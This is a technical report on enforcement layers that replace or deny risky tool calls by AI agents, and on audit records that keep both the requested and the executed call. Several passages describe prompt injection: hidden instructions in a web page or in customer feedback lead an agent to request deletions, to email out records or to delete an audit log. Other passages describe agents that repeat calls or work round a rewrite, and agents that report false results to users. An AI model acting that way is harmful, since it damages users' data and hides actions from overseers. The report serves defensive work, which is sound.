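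A language model doesn't usually learn from each tool call as it works, but developers can train later models on transcripts of agent runs. A transcript that shows `delete_folder` followed by "Completed" pairs the risky request with apparent success, as in the first row. If the framework renames the call to `quarantine_folder`, the transcript shows a cautious choice that the model never made. If the transcript keeps both the requested and executed calls, the developer can decide how to use them in training. None of the tests of language-model agents described here trains a model on substituted calls, so the size of the effect on later models is unknown.

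### When a result is wrong but looks normal

Tests of faulty tools offer the nearest evidence on how agents cope with a substitution that is silent toward them.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a benchmark called ToolMaze from 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. They ran each task once without faults and once with each of four kinds of fault. Each fault was either explicit, such as a "not found" error, or implicit, meaning the tool returned a well-formed but wrong result with no error code, and it affected either the first call only or every call to the tool. Recovery meant retrying after a temporary fault, finding another route, or giving up sensibly if no route existed.

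The table gives the average recovery rates of nine models when their instructions warned them that tools might fail.

| Kind of fault | First call only | Every call |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Plausible but wrong result | 27.7% | 17.6% |

On average, recovery was 37.15 percentage points lower when there was no error message. Without the general warning, some models almost never finished the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked, but about 6% when a tool returned wrong results without an error. With the warning, it completed 25% to 28%. Larger models did better, but among the open models, each tenfold increase in size added only about 5 points to recovery, compared with about 18 to ordinary task success.

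ToolMaze doesn't test undisclosed substitution. Some of its wrong results contain a clue, such as a negative number of items in stock. A silent quarantine that returns "Completed" gives no such clue, so it should be even harder for an agent to detect. However, a ToolMaze fault usually blocks the task, while a quarantine may do everything the user needed. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that agents tend to believe false results, but it can't show how often a false report about a substitution causes harm.

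*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) comes closer, because the wrong results in its tests contain no sign that they are wrong. Agents queried a catalogue of 400 records to count how many met two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the service could, for instance, ignore one condition and return a believable but wrong number. The software around the agent could detect this with extra queries, for example by checking that the records that meet a condition and those that don't add up to the total.

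Across seven open models, the way the software acted on a failed check made an enormous difference.

| What the agent received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The wrong number alone | 74.0% |
| The wrong number and a warning | 70.1% |
| The same, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| No number, because the software withheld it | 1.7% |

The agents registered the warning but gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Newer models have the same weakness. Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in 70.2% of faulty runs without protection and 0.5% with it.

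This suggests that an operator who wants to disclose a substitution needs to do more than add a note beside a misleading result. If the result reads "Completed" with a note that an operator rule applied, many agents may still tell the user that the folder is gone. The layer should replace "Completed" with a report of the quarantine. The software in these tests could usually only withhold a bad number, but the layer can supply the correct result because it ran the call.

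The content of the note also matters. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, used 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks and attached a notice whenever a tool result broke an expected pattern. The notice named the problem and listed other tools the agent could use. Across four models, task completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In another test, a notice without the list of tools did no better than no notice, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. More detail about the fault made no measurable difference, though the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. These results support including next steps in a quarantine note.

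Notices can also do harm. On tasks without faults, some notices appeared by mistake. Five runs succeeded only with notices on and five only with them off, so the notices had no net effect on the number of successes. An enforcement layer can avoid most false notices about substitution because it doesn't have to infer whether a substitution took place.

The benchmark *PlanBench-XL* (2026) swaps tools without telling the agent. The agent searches a large collection for suitable tools, and the environment replaces some of the search results with other tools. The swap happens before the agent chooses a tool, so the requested and executed calls still match.

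### The missing comparison

As of October 2026, no published study appears to compare denial, silent substitution and disclosed substitution on the same tasks. LEANGUARD's tests compare two forms of denial, and Dip and colleagues compare warnings with withheld results. Krasowski and colleagues compare replacement with other methods, but they do not compare replacing an action with and without telling the agent. An operator choosing between these responses for tool calls has to combine evidence from experiments on different problems.

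A direct comparison would give the same agent the same task under each condition, in a test environment that the researchers reset each time. For the folder example, the conditions could be:

| Condition | What runs | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | `delete_folder` | The ordinary result |
| Bare denial | Nothing | "Denied" |
| Denial with advice | Nothing, until the agent makes a new call | The reason and a suggestion to use quarantine |
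| Silent substitution | `quarantine_folder` | "Completed" |
| Disclosed substitution | `quarantine_folder` | A statement that the folder is in quarantine and was not deleted |
| Disclosed substitution with next steps | `quarantine_folder` | The same, with how to restore the folder or request permanent deletion |

The last two conditions are separate because of Panthi and Abdelfattah's result. If they were combined, a benefit of next steps could be mistaken for a benefit of disclosure.

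The choice of tasks could decide the result. If every user only wants a folder out of the way, quarantine will look excellent, so the set should also include users who need disk space today or must erase personal data, for whom quarantine fails. It should include requests that come from an attacker's text instead of the user, since a substitution may be better than the requested action in those cases. Some tasks should continue well past the deletion, for example by creating a new folder at the same path, so that a false belief that the original was deleted has time to cause problems.

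The researchers would need to measure at least four things. They should check the drive's final state to see whether the risky action ran and whether the user's purpose was met. They should compare the agent's final message with what happened, because an agent can complete the task and still misinform the user. They should count repeated requests and attempts to reach the same result through another tool. They should also record the extra calls and time.

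The number of tasks depends on how large a difference matters. For paired yes-or-no outcomes, a standard approximation is:

**n = (1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²))² / d²**

Here n is the number of tasks, q is the share of tasks on which two conditions give different outcomes, and d is the difference in success rates the study should detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If q is 20%, the study needs about 155 tasks to detect a difference of 10 percentage points and about 625 to detect one of 5 points. The gap between the two forms of denial in the LEANGUARD tests was only 2 points, so a small study could easily miss it. Running more models on the same tasks would show whether the result holds across models, but it wouldn't replace a larger set of tasks. Comparing every pair of the six conditions would also require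 a stricter significance level, and so more tasks.

A test with agents alone would not measure how well reviewers understand the record. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, planted faults in 240 multi-step runs and report that fuller records exposed violations that did not appear in logs of tool calls alone. A similar test could compare ways of recording substituted calls. Researchers would give reviewers the record of a run with only the requested call, only the executed call, or both, and ask them what the agent requested, what ran and who decided on the change. Each reviewer should get only one version of a given run, because anyone who has read the full record already knows the answers.

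## Problems reported when a request is changed without notice

Suppose the user in the folder example needs disk space for tonight's backup. The backup needs 50 GB and the disk has 10 GB free, so the user asks the agent to free another 40 GB by clearing out old reports. The agent requests `delete_folder` for `/srv/reports/2024`, which holds 40 GB. The enforcement layer runs `quarantine_folder` instead and returns "Completed". But quarantining only moves the folder elsewhere on the same disk, which still has 10 GB free.

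An agent that doesn't check the free space will report that the backup can go ahead, and the backup will fail during the night. A more careful agent will check, find 10 GB free, and have to explain why a deletion that succeeded freed no space. Its context doesn't mention a quarantine, so it may conclude that another program is filling the disk and look for more to delete.

| Folder the agent asks to delete | Size | Total freed, going by the tool results | Total actually freed |
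|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/reports/2024` | 40 GB | 40 GB | 0 GB |
| `/srv/exports` | 25 GB | 65 GB | 0 GB |
| `/srv/video-drafts` | 30 GB | 95 GB | 0 GB |

After three requests, the layer has moved three folders totaling 95 GB, two of which the user never mentioned, and there is still no room for the backup. The agent may tell the user that it deleted 95 GB and that something keeps filling the disk, so an administrator goes looking for a program that doesn't exist. Or the agent may try the command line, and if the layer doesn't cover `rm`, the next deletion is permanent. If nobody notices within 30 days, the system erases all three folders.

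If the first result had shown that the folder was in quarantine on the same disk and that no space was free, the agent could have told the user before changing anything else.

### Which of these failures people have documented

This chain of events is invented, but some evidence supports its parts. In the table, "documented" means that a product's documentation or a specific user report describes the failure, and "inferred" means that the failure follows from how these systems work but has no known case.

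| Failure | In the disk example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief in the agent | The agent treats the folder as gone | Documented for faulty tools, inferred for substitution |
| Wrong report to the user | "I freed 40 GB" | Documented for faulty tools, inferred for substitution |
| Repeated action | The agent requests the same deletion again | Documented after a person edited a call, inferred for substitution |
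| Compensating action | The agent deletes other folders to make up the shortfall | Documented for Kubernetes, inferred for agents |
| Later check that sees only the new name | An approval rule for `delete_folder` doesn't match `quarantine_folder` | Inferred |
| Broader credentials | The quarantine tool moves a folder that the user had no right to delete | Inferred |
| Ignored rewrite | The deletion runs after all | Documented for changed arguments, inferred for replaced tools |

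The first two rows are based on controlled tests such as ToolMaze, in which agents often accepted plausible but wrong results. Renaming a call can cause approval mismatches in agent frameworks, and the row on later checks follows from this.

No published report appears to describe a replacement tool misusing broader credentials in an agent framework. The nearest evidence comes from Kubernetes, where operators can install code called admission controllers to check and change requests. Jarvinen, in *Admission Control, We Have a Problem*, compares these controllers to operating system kernel modules because both run with elevated privileges. The risk is plausible in agent frameworks because an enforcement layer that serves many users may need similar privileges to reach all their folders.

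### Rewrites that never took effect

In the best-documented failure, the layer returns a safer call but the original runs anyway. Several reports concern Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, whose hooks can return new arguments in a field called `updated_input`.

In *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, a forum thread from summer 2026, a user asked Cursor's agent to create a file containing a known sentence. A hook replaced the sentence in the request with a marker. The hook ran and Cursor logged its output correctly, but the file still contained the original sentence. The hook was also set to require the user's approval, but no prompt appeared. Cursor confirmed the fault and explained that for the Write tool, only a changed file path takes effect. It also said that Cursor accepts approval requests from this kind of hook but doesn't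 yet enforce them.

The reply offered two workarounds. A second hook can correct the file after the agent writes it, but the original content will briefly be on the disk. If that is unacceptable, the first hook can deny the write rather than rewrite it, and tell the agent to send a corrected call. According to the same reply, changes to shell commands do take effect in Cursor, so a hook that turns `rm` into `mv` should work there.

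An earlier thread, *`preToolUse` hook `updated_input` is silently ignored for the `Task` tool*, includes logs from 16 February 2026. The `Task` tool starts a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the work. A hook was meant to add a secret code to the subagent's instructions. When the user asked the subagent for the code, it could not report it, and its log contained only the original instructions. Cursor acknowledged the gap. An operator who relied on this hook to give subagents a rule against deletion would have had no protection and would not have seen an error message.

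*Bug: `beforeSubmitPrompt` hook `updated_input` is silently stripped* describes a third case, in which a rewrite was dropped without an error. A user tried to change the text of a prompt, and Cursor replied that this hook had never supported this. Cursor's validator doesn't reject unknown fields, so the hook's output passed the check and Cursor ignored the extra field. A validator that rejected unknown fields would have exposed the mistake on the first test.

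The evidence for Claude Code is a user's account. *rtk* shortens the output of shell commands to save on model usage, by rewriting the commands through a hook. *Exit 3 `updatedInput` mutations silently dropped in permissive Claude Code Bash modes* (2026), an issue filed on 11 April, reports that when Claude Code is set to run shell commands without asking, it drops some of these rewrites and runs the original commands. The affected hook returns a new command but no decision, which was expected to make Claude Code ask the user.

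The reporter noticed that the session log contained the original command. This is weak evidence that the original command ran, because a log may keep the requested call even when a different one ran. The output is better evidence, because it listed the file's permissions, owner, size and date, as the ordinary command does, while *rtk*'s version would have printed only the name and size. Anthropic's documentation describes different behaviour, in which the changed call goes through the ordinary permission check. The report may describe a bug that Anthropic has since fixed, or a detail of one user's setup. An operator can test which command runs in a given version by rewriting a harmless command so that the two forms produce different output.

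One hook can also stop another from working. *Claude Code hooks fire unreliably* cites an open issue in which the last of several hooks overwrites an earlier hook's new arguments, even if the last hook returned none. *Cursor Hooks Bug* reports that Cursor runs only the first hook in a list. Neither claim comes with confirmation from the company. If both are accurate, adding a harmless logging hook could erase a safety rewrite in Claude Code and prevent the safety hook from running at all in Cursor.

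A copy of the original request made in a hook may be incomplete. In *preToolUse hook drops line range parameters (offset/limit) on ReadFile tool calls (v3.2.18)*, Cursor confirmed that the hook received only a file's path, although the agent had also specified which lines to read. A record made in the hook would show a request for the whole file. If the hook dropped `dry_run: true` from a deletion request, the record would show a real deletion when the agent had requested only a preview.

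In both confirmed cases of ignored arguments, the hook ran and returned the right output, so a test that checks only whether the hook ran would have passed. The users found the fault because they used a unique marker and looked for it in the file or in the subagent's answer. An operator can do the same by requesting that a test folder be deleted and then checking the drive. Since these faults vary by tool and version, the operator should repeat the test for each tool and after each upgrade.

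These reports do not show how often rewrites fail. They cover only the failures that people noticed and chose to report, and they do not count the rewrites that worked. The *rtk* project has about 48,000 stars on GitHub, yet the issue had one comment and three reactions. Perhaps the fault affected few people, or few of them checked. Silent failures are especially likely to go unreported. A user of *rtk* may notice that the expected savings are missing, but has no similar sign when a rarely applied safety rule fails. Popular products also attract more reports, so the number of threads about Cursor is not evidence that its hooks are worse than others. To measure the failure rate, an operator would have to compare the rewrites that hooks returned with the calls that the tools received.

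### Repeated calls and systems that change things back

Even when a rewrite takes effect, the agent may still try to get the original result. LangChain lets a person edit a tool call before it runs. In *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*, lesong36 reports that after such an edit, the model called the same tool again with its original arguments. A likely reason is that the conversation contained a request for one thing and a result for another, so the task looked unfinished.

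LangChain's *human in the loop* now advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because large changes may lead the model to run the tool several times or act unexpectedly. By this standard, replacing a deletion with a quarantine is a very large change. LangChain also has a setting that adds text before the result of an edited call to tell the model about the edit. The developers evidently thought that leaving the model uninformed was part of the problem, though the setting's existence doesn't prove that the text prevents repeated calls.

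The harm from repeating a request depends on the tool. A second request to delete a folder that is already in quarantine will probably fail because the path is empty. Repeating an email is worse. If a layer redirects a message to a test address and the agent sends it again, the outcome depends on whether the rule also catches the second call.

People who work with Kubernetes have more experience with software that reacts to changed requests. Kubernetes does much of its work through control loops, programs that repeatedly compare the system's actual state with the desired state and correct any difference. An agent with a goal such as "free 40 GB" behaves similarly. The Kubernetes term for the operator's code that rewrites requests is "mutating webhook".

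Kubernetes warns that users may be confused when the object they get back differs from the one they tried to create, and that control loops may break for the same reason. It advises webhook authors to fill in fields the request left empty and avoid overwriting fields it set. A post on admission controllers (Kubernetes, 2019) gave the potentially confusing effects of mutating webhooks as a reason to disable them or restrict who can create them.

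*Mutating policies*, from the Kubernetes software vendor SUSE, also documents compensating actions. Like Kubernetes, it warns of endless loops in which another controller keeps undoing a change. SUSE suggests applying the change to the lowest or highest type of object involved, but adds that loops can still occur at the highest. The agent in the disk example is in a similar position because its deletions don't free any space, so it gets no closer to its goal.

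If operators applied the Kubernetes advice to tool calls, adding a missing `retention_days` would be fine, but changing a value the agent had set would be suspect. Kubernetes doesn't follow the advice strictly, though. One of its own controllers, `AlwaysPullImages`, makes every new group of containers fetch its program files again, whatever the request specified. This prevents users from running private software that someone else had downloaded to the machine with their own credentials. The controller is off by default, so an administrator has to decide that the protection justifies the override. It seems reasonable to require the same decision before overriding tool calls.

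The comparison is limited because these webhooks rewrite objects but don't replace one operation with another. A deletion request contains no new object to change, so a webhook can allow or refuse the deletion but can't turn it into a move. In agent terms, people have long used Kubernetes for argument rewriting but have little experience using it for tool substitution.

### How Kubernetes keeps the original request

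Kubernetes can keep the request as the caller sent it and note each webhook's change. Its *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* defines a `requestObject` field, which holds the object before Kubernetes converts it, fills in default values or passes it to admission controllers. The `responseObject` field holds the object that Kubernetes returned.

The notes on changes are annotations, short labelled entries in the audit event. Kubernetes gives them these names:

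- `mutation.webhook.admission.k8s.io/round_{round idx}_index_{order idx}` identifies a webhook that ran and records whether it changed the object.
- `patch.webhook.admission.k8s.io/round_{round idx}_index_{order idx}` contains the change itself, as a list of edits.

Both numbers start at zero. The first is the round, and the second is the webhook's place in the sequence. Rounds are numbered because Kubernetes may run a webhook again after others have changed the object. This explains why the server may call the same webhook twice for one request, a question Cai asks developers in *Admission Webhooks Configuration and Debugging Best Practices*.

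How much of this Kubernetes keeps depends on the audit level that the administrator sets.

| Audit level | Original object | Which webhook changed it | The change itself | Object returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `None` (default) | No | No | No | No |
| `Metadata` | No | Yes | No | No |
| `Request` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `RequestResponse` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At the `Metadata` level, a reviewer can tell that a webhook changed something but not what. A code comment in Kubernetes' *package mutating* explains that the edits need the higher level because they alter the request body and so can reveal parts of it. An administrator who chose not to store request bodies presumably doesn't want fragments of them in the log either.

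The annotations cover webhooks, so they don't seem to include changes by built-in controllers such as `AlwaysPullImages`. To find those, a reviewer would have to compare the original object with the returned one. What the reviewer can see depends on the audit level the administrator chose. The annotations are also attached to the audit event and not to the object, so a user who looks up the object afterwards won't find them there. A webhook can tell the caller about the change by attaching a warning to its response, but this is up to the webhook's author, and Kubernetes may cut off a warning of more than 256 characters.

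### ChatGPT conversations moved to another model

A dispute about ChatGPT in September 2025 shows how users can react when they discover a replacement on their own. Some subscribers who had picked GPT-4o found that another model was answering. In this case, OpenAI replaced a model rather than a tool, and it overrode the user's own choice.

*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's self-published account, gives a timeline. On 2 September, an OpenAI blog post mentioned a routing system for moments of "acute distress". On 27 September, a post on X reported that ChatGPT was sending some prompts to a model called `gpt-5-chat-safety`, which OpenAI had not documented. OpenAI responded the next day.

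Willison (2025) quotes a response from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system that could switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics. The switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder noted that these topics went far beyond the acute distress mentioned in the earlier announcement.

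Users complained mostly about choice and secrecy. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes a user who objected to "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". In *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber complained of receiving answers from GPT-5 with GPT-4o selected. This subscriber could see "GPT-5" listed under the answers, so at least some users could tell that the model had changed, but only after the answer was finished, when it was too late to object. The menu still showed the model they had chosen.

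OpenAI had a serious reason for the system, since a person in distress may need a more careful answer than the chosen model gives. The users who complained may not be typical, and their complaints don't show that the routed answers were worse. But the complaints reveal a weakness in telling people only when they ask, because someone who doesn't suspect a change has no reason to ask. A general announcement has the same weakness. An employee who reads in a company handbook that the system may quarantine deleted folders still won't know that a particular folder was quarantined and is taking up disk space.

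Without notice, users also have difficulty confirming or ruling out a suspected change later. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread about OpenAI's 2026 models, users claim that the interface named one model while a smaller one answered. Nobody in the discussion could prove this from the answers alone, one participant noted that such comparisons are never exact, and the claims remain unverified. If users could see a record of which model answered each message, they could confirm or refute the claims.

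### Whether to tell the agent

There are serious reasons to hide a substitution from the agent. If every replaced call returns a note about the rule, instructions that an attacker has planted in a document can make the agent try different paths or tool names until a call goes through without a note. A plain "Completed" gives the attacker less information. Hiding the substitution may also keep the task on track, since an agent that learns of it might repeat the request or look for a way around it.

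The secrecy is weaker than it seems, though. In the disk example, a manipulated agent could discover the quarantine by checking the free space or searching for the folder. A note such as "The folder was not deleted and is in quarantine" can also describe the outcome without revealing which paths or tools the rule covers. It does confirm that this call triggered a rule, but so does a denial, and few operators would give up denials for that reason. An operator worried about probing can limit the number of attempts and alert a person when many calls are replaced. Credentials that don't permit deletion protect the folder even if the attacker knows every rule.

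Replacing a call silently keeps the task on track only if the replacement serves the purpose of the request, and even a mild rewrite can fail to do that. *rtk*'s short file listing is fine for an agent that needs names and sizes, but an agent that needs to find out who owns a file would get neither the owner nor an explanation for the omission.

Not telling the agent about a change is easiest to defend when the operator has good reason to think that someone is manipulating the agent. For example, if the agent tries to email customer records to an unknown address, the layer might put the message in a holding folder. Telling the agent could lead it to try another way of following the planted instructions, so the operator may prefer a vague reply such as "Request processed". This is better than "Email sent", which is false. The agent may still tell the user that the email went out, so the layer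 should pause the session or have a person look at it soon.

The case for telling the agent about the change is much stronger in ordinary cases, where the agent is trying to do what the user asked. In the disk example, the agent is honest and the rule is reasonable, and nearly all the damage happens because the agent isn't told about the quarantine.

An operator who does keep the agent in the dark can still inform everyone else, because the messages travel separately. In a July 2025 version of its hook documentation, Anthropic specified that when a hook approved a call, Claude Code showed the hook's reason to the user but not to Claude. When a hook blocked a call, Claude received the reason. For the email, the messages could be:

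| Party | Where the message appears | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tool result | "Request processed" |
| User | Notice from the application, outside the conversation | "An email with customer records is on hold. It has not gone out." |
| Reviewer | Audit record | The requested call, the executed call, the rule, and who received which message |

If the user is the suspected attacker, the operator may have to delay the notice to the user, but that is no reason to leave anything out of the audit record. Keeping the change from the agent also takes some care. The agent can learn of it if the user pastes the notice into the conversation and asks about it, or if the operator stores the audit record in a folder that the agent can read.

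## What an audit record must contain, and what standards and law require

Suppose an operator's agents make 1,000 tool calls in a week, and the log stores only the calls that ran. It lists 60 calls to `quarantine_folder` and none to `delete_folder`. A manager reading this log would probably conclude that the agents handle old files carefully. If the log also stored the requested tool names, the manager could see that some of those 60 calls were originally requests for `delete_folder`.

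| | Executed calls only | Requested and executed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantines that ran | 60 | 60 |
| Quarantines the agent requested itself | Unknown | 8 |
| Deletions the layer replaced with a quarantine | Unknown | 52 |
| Replaced deletions in session 218 | Unknown | 45 |
| Replaced deletions elsewhere | Unknown | 7, in seven different sessions |

In this invented week, the agent in session 218 read one web page just before its first deletion request. The page may have contained planted instructions, or the agent may have misapplied an ordinary article about freeing disk space. Either way, someone should investigate quickly.

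If the log includes session identifiers, a reviewer could notice 45 quarantines in one session even without the requested names. But a burst of quarantines looks like cleanup, so few reviewers would investigate it.

### What people use the requested call for

A working substitution rule hides the effects of a manipulated or faulty agent. Nothing is permanently deleted at first, so nobody complains, and the 45 requests may be the only early sign. Similarly, if an operator switches to a new model that requests deletions four times as often, the log of executed calls shows only more quarantines.

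The other seven deletions may point to a bad rule. If the user needed disk space in five of them and later asked an administrator to erase the folder, the operator could change the rule so that the agent asks the user first. Conversely, an operator who finds no deletions in months of logs may remove the rule as unnecessary, even though it prevented them.

The requested call also matters after an incident. Suppose a user looks for a folder on day 40, after the system has erased it from quarantine. An investigator with a log of only executed calls would conclude that the agent chose a 30-day quarantine and failed to mention it, although the operator chose both the quarantine and its length. The investigator needs both the requested and executed calls to work out whether to correct the agent, the rule or the notice to the user.

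### A sample record

The layer can write the record in three entries with the same call identifier. For the folder example, they might contain:

| Entry | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Call identifier | `call_7f3a` |
| | Time | 5 October 2026, 14:02:11.204 UTC |
| | Session, agent and user | 214, `files-agent`, employee 3391 |
| | Source of the request | User's message 1 |
| | Requested tool | `delete_folder` |
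| | Requested arguments | `path`: `/srv/reports/2024`; `recursive`: true; `retention_days`: 0 |
| Decision | Call identifier | `call_7f3a` |
| | Time | 14:02:11.209 |
| | Decision | Substitute `quarantine_folder` |
| | Rule and version | `shared-folder-deletion`, version 4 |
| | Reason | Deletions on the shared drive must be recoverable |
| | Approver of the rule | Storage administrator, 14 September 2026 |
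| | Approver of this call | Nobody; the rule doesn't require approval |
| Result | Call identifier | `call_7f3a` |
| | Start and end | 14:02:11.215 to 14:02:12.871 |
| | Executed tool | `quarantine_folder` |
| | Executed arguments | `path`: `/srv/reports/2024`; `retention_days`: 30 |
| | Account used | `quarantine-service` |
| | Result | Success; recoverable until 4 November 2026 |
| | Agent told | Yes: "Not deleted. An operator rule moved the folder to quarantine, where it is recoverable for 30 days." |
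| | User told | Yes, by a notice in the application at 14:02:13 |

The record needs the rule's version number because the operator may change the rule later, and a reviewer needs to see the version that applied at the time. It has separate approver fields for the rule and the call because a person who approved the rule in September didn't approve this particular call. "Nobody" is better than a blank, which could also mean that the layer failed to record the approver.

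The last entry should record which tool ran and with what arguments. This information should come from the tool itself if possible, since a framework may ignore a rewrite.

Existing logs often lack some of these fields. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed recorded agent runs through an automatic monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the monitor's general rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. They also recommend counting how often the system has used each approval, because an agent that retries or resumes after a crash may use one approval several times.

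### Writing the request first, outside the agent

The layer should write the request entry before it changes anything. If the program then crashes halfway through moving the folder, the reviewer finds a request and a decision without a result, and knows to check the drive. If the layer wrote everything at the end, the log would not show the move at all. For risky calls, it is sensible to refuse the call if the layer can't write the request entry.

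*Agentao* similarly requires every call that runs to have a decision event, then a start event, then a completion or failure event. Denied and cancelled calls also get a decision and a final outcome. Each call the model proposes has a stable identifier that links these events, even when different model providers represent calls differently. The design has no quantitative evaluation, so its benefit to reviewers is untested.

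The agent shouldn't write the record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. A manipulated agent could write that the user had asked for a quarantine. An agent that hasn't been manipulated would still record a deletion if the layer had substituted a quarantine and returned only "Completed".

The agent also shouldn't be able to change the log. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), a design for a firewall and audit layer, gives the example of an agent that is supposed to summarise customer feedback. Instructions hidden in the feedback lead it to request a database command that deletes a table called `audit_log`. If the agent's database account can delete that table and nothing stops the command, the evidence of the attack is deleted with the rest of the log.

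### Tracing a request back to its cause

In session 218, the deletion requests came after the agent read the web page, but this doesn't prove that the page caused them. A reviewer can make a stronger case that it did if the record links each request to the material the agent had read.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on such links. It uses "execution provenance" to mean a graph of an agent's run, in which labelled relationships connect documents, tool calls, results and other items. It distinguishes influence from support. For example, a web page may have led the agent to delete folders without giving it a good reason to.

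To record a substitution, this graph would need a link from the requested call to the executed one, labelled with the rule that triggered the substitution. Without that link, the trail from the web page would end at a deletion that never ran, and the graph would not show what caused the quarantine.

The survey also found few reports of tamper-protected traces. Its collection came from following citations from 15 starting works, so it may have missed some systems.

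Shah and Kathrotia's test provides some evidence that these links help. Half of its 240 runs contained planted faults and half were harmless. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7% of the faults, while their full record exposed 98.3%. The full record also let them identify the exact step that caused the problem in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 48.3% when the links between inputs and outputs were removed. They designed the record to capture these kinds of fault, so it would probably do less well on unexpected ones.

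### Secrets in the arguments

Tool arguments can contain passwords, personal data or whole confidential documents, so keeping the requested call can create another place from which they could leak. For example, if a layer holds back an email because it contains customer records, a complete log of the request still stores those records.

The simplest remedy is redaction, which replaces the sensitive value with a marker. A reviewer can tell that the call contained a password but can't tell whether another call used the same one.

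A hash is a short code computed from data, and the same data always produces the same code. If the requested and executed paths have the same hash, the layer acted on the path that the agent named. It is impractical to recover the data from the hash, but an attacker can test guesses. If the path is `/srv/patients/okafor`, anyone with a list of patients can hash the path for each name and look for a match.

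A keyed hash, also called an HMAC, prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation. People without the key can still compare two hashes but can't test guesses. The operator should therefore store the key separately from the log.

Reviewers need to read some of the logged values, so the log shouldn't hash everything. If it held only a keyed hash of `retention_days`, a reviewer without the key couldn't tell 0 from 30. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, and an encrypted or access-controlled store for text that people need to review. In the folder example, the tool names, the rule and the retention period can probably stay readable in the main log, while a path containing a patient's name goes in the restricted store.

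### Detecting changes to the log

Someone with access to the log may want to alter it, for example to hide a mistake in a rule. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the hash of each entry in the calculation for the next. In Aegis, the formula is:

**hₙ = SHA-256(dataₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)**

Here dataₙ is the content of entry n, hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, ‖ joins the two, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes `delete_folder` to `quarantine_folder` in entry 200, the entry's hash no longer matches the stored one. If they also replace the stored hash, entry 201 fails the check, and so on to the end of the log.

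An attacker who can rewrite the whole log could alter an entry and recompute every later hash. Digital signatures make this harder because the layer signs each entry with a private key, and the attacker can't produce valid signatures for altered entries without that key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Aegis uses Ed25519 signatures, with a separate key for each agent. An operator should make sure that the agent's own program can't read its private key, since otherwise an attacker who controls the program could sign false entries.

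Signatures and chains don't reveal that someone has cut entries off the end, because the remaining entries still match. To detect this, the operator can regularly send the latest hash to a separate system. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder can publish summary hashes on a public ledger. In tests on artificial data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries, and attempts to create a second version of the history.

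The published tests of Aegis mostly concern its firewall. The firewall searches a call's arguments for 22 patterns of attack, applies the operator's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. Yuan and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 attacks | All blocked |
| 500 harmless calls | 6 wrongly flagged |
| Delay over 1,000 calls | Median 8.3 milliseconds; 99% took 23.1 or less |

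The attacks used known techniques, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the firewall may miss new ones. All six false alarms were ordinary database queries with an "or" condition. The tests did not include attempts to alter the log. The chain and signatures use well-established methods, so the main doubt is whether this implementation uses them correctly and keeps its keys safe.

These methods protect whatever the layer wrote, even if the record is incomplete. A signed log that contains only executed calls would pass every check but omit all 52 deletion requests.

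### Five conditions for a reliable audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions a record must meet before an auditor can reach a well-founded judgment. The last column applies them to the folder example.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Both calls, with their arguments and the result |
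| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier denials, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply with policy? | Every field the policy refers to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The user, the agent, the rule and its approver |
| Evidence integrity | Can I trust the record? | Protection such as a signed hash chain |

Context can change the meaning of a tool call. In one example, the log shows that an agent read customer records and sent an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier email and a person had approved a revised version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the second email was a proper correction or a way around the policy.

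The condition on policy is the most useful for substitution. Nian and colleagues allow three answers to whether an agent complied with a policy: yes, no, and impossible to decide from the record. They prove that if the policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, compliance is always impossible to decide, however many events the log contains.

Suppose one policy forbids an agent from requesting more than ten deletions in a session, and another forbids running any deletion tool on the shared drive. Checking the first requires the name of each tool the agent requested, and checking the second requires the name of each tool that ran, so the log must record both. In the example week, session 218 broke the first policy and no session broke the second.

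Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering from 0 to 3. Level 0 has none, level 1 prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures. They place Aegis, which some of them developed, at level 3.

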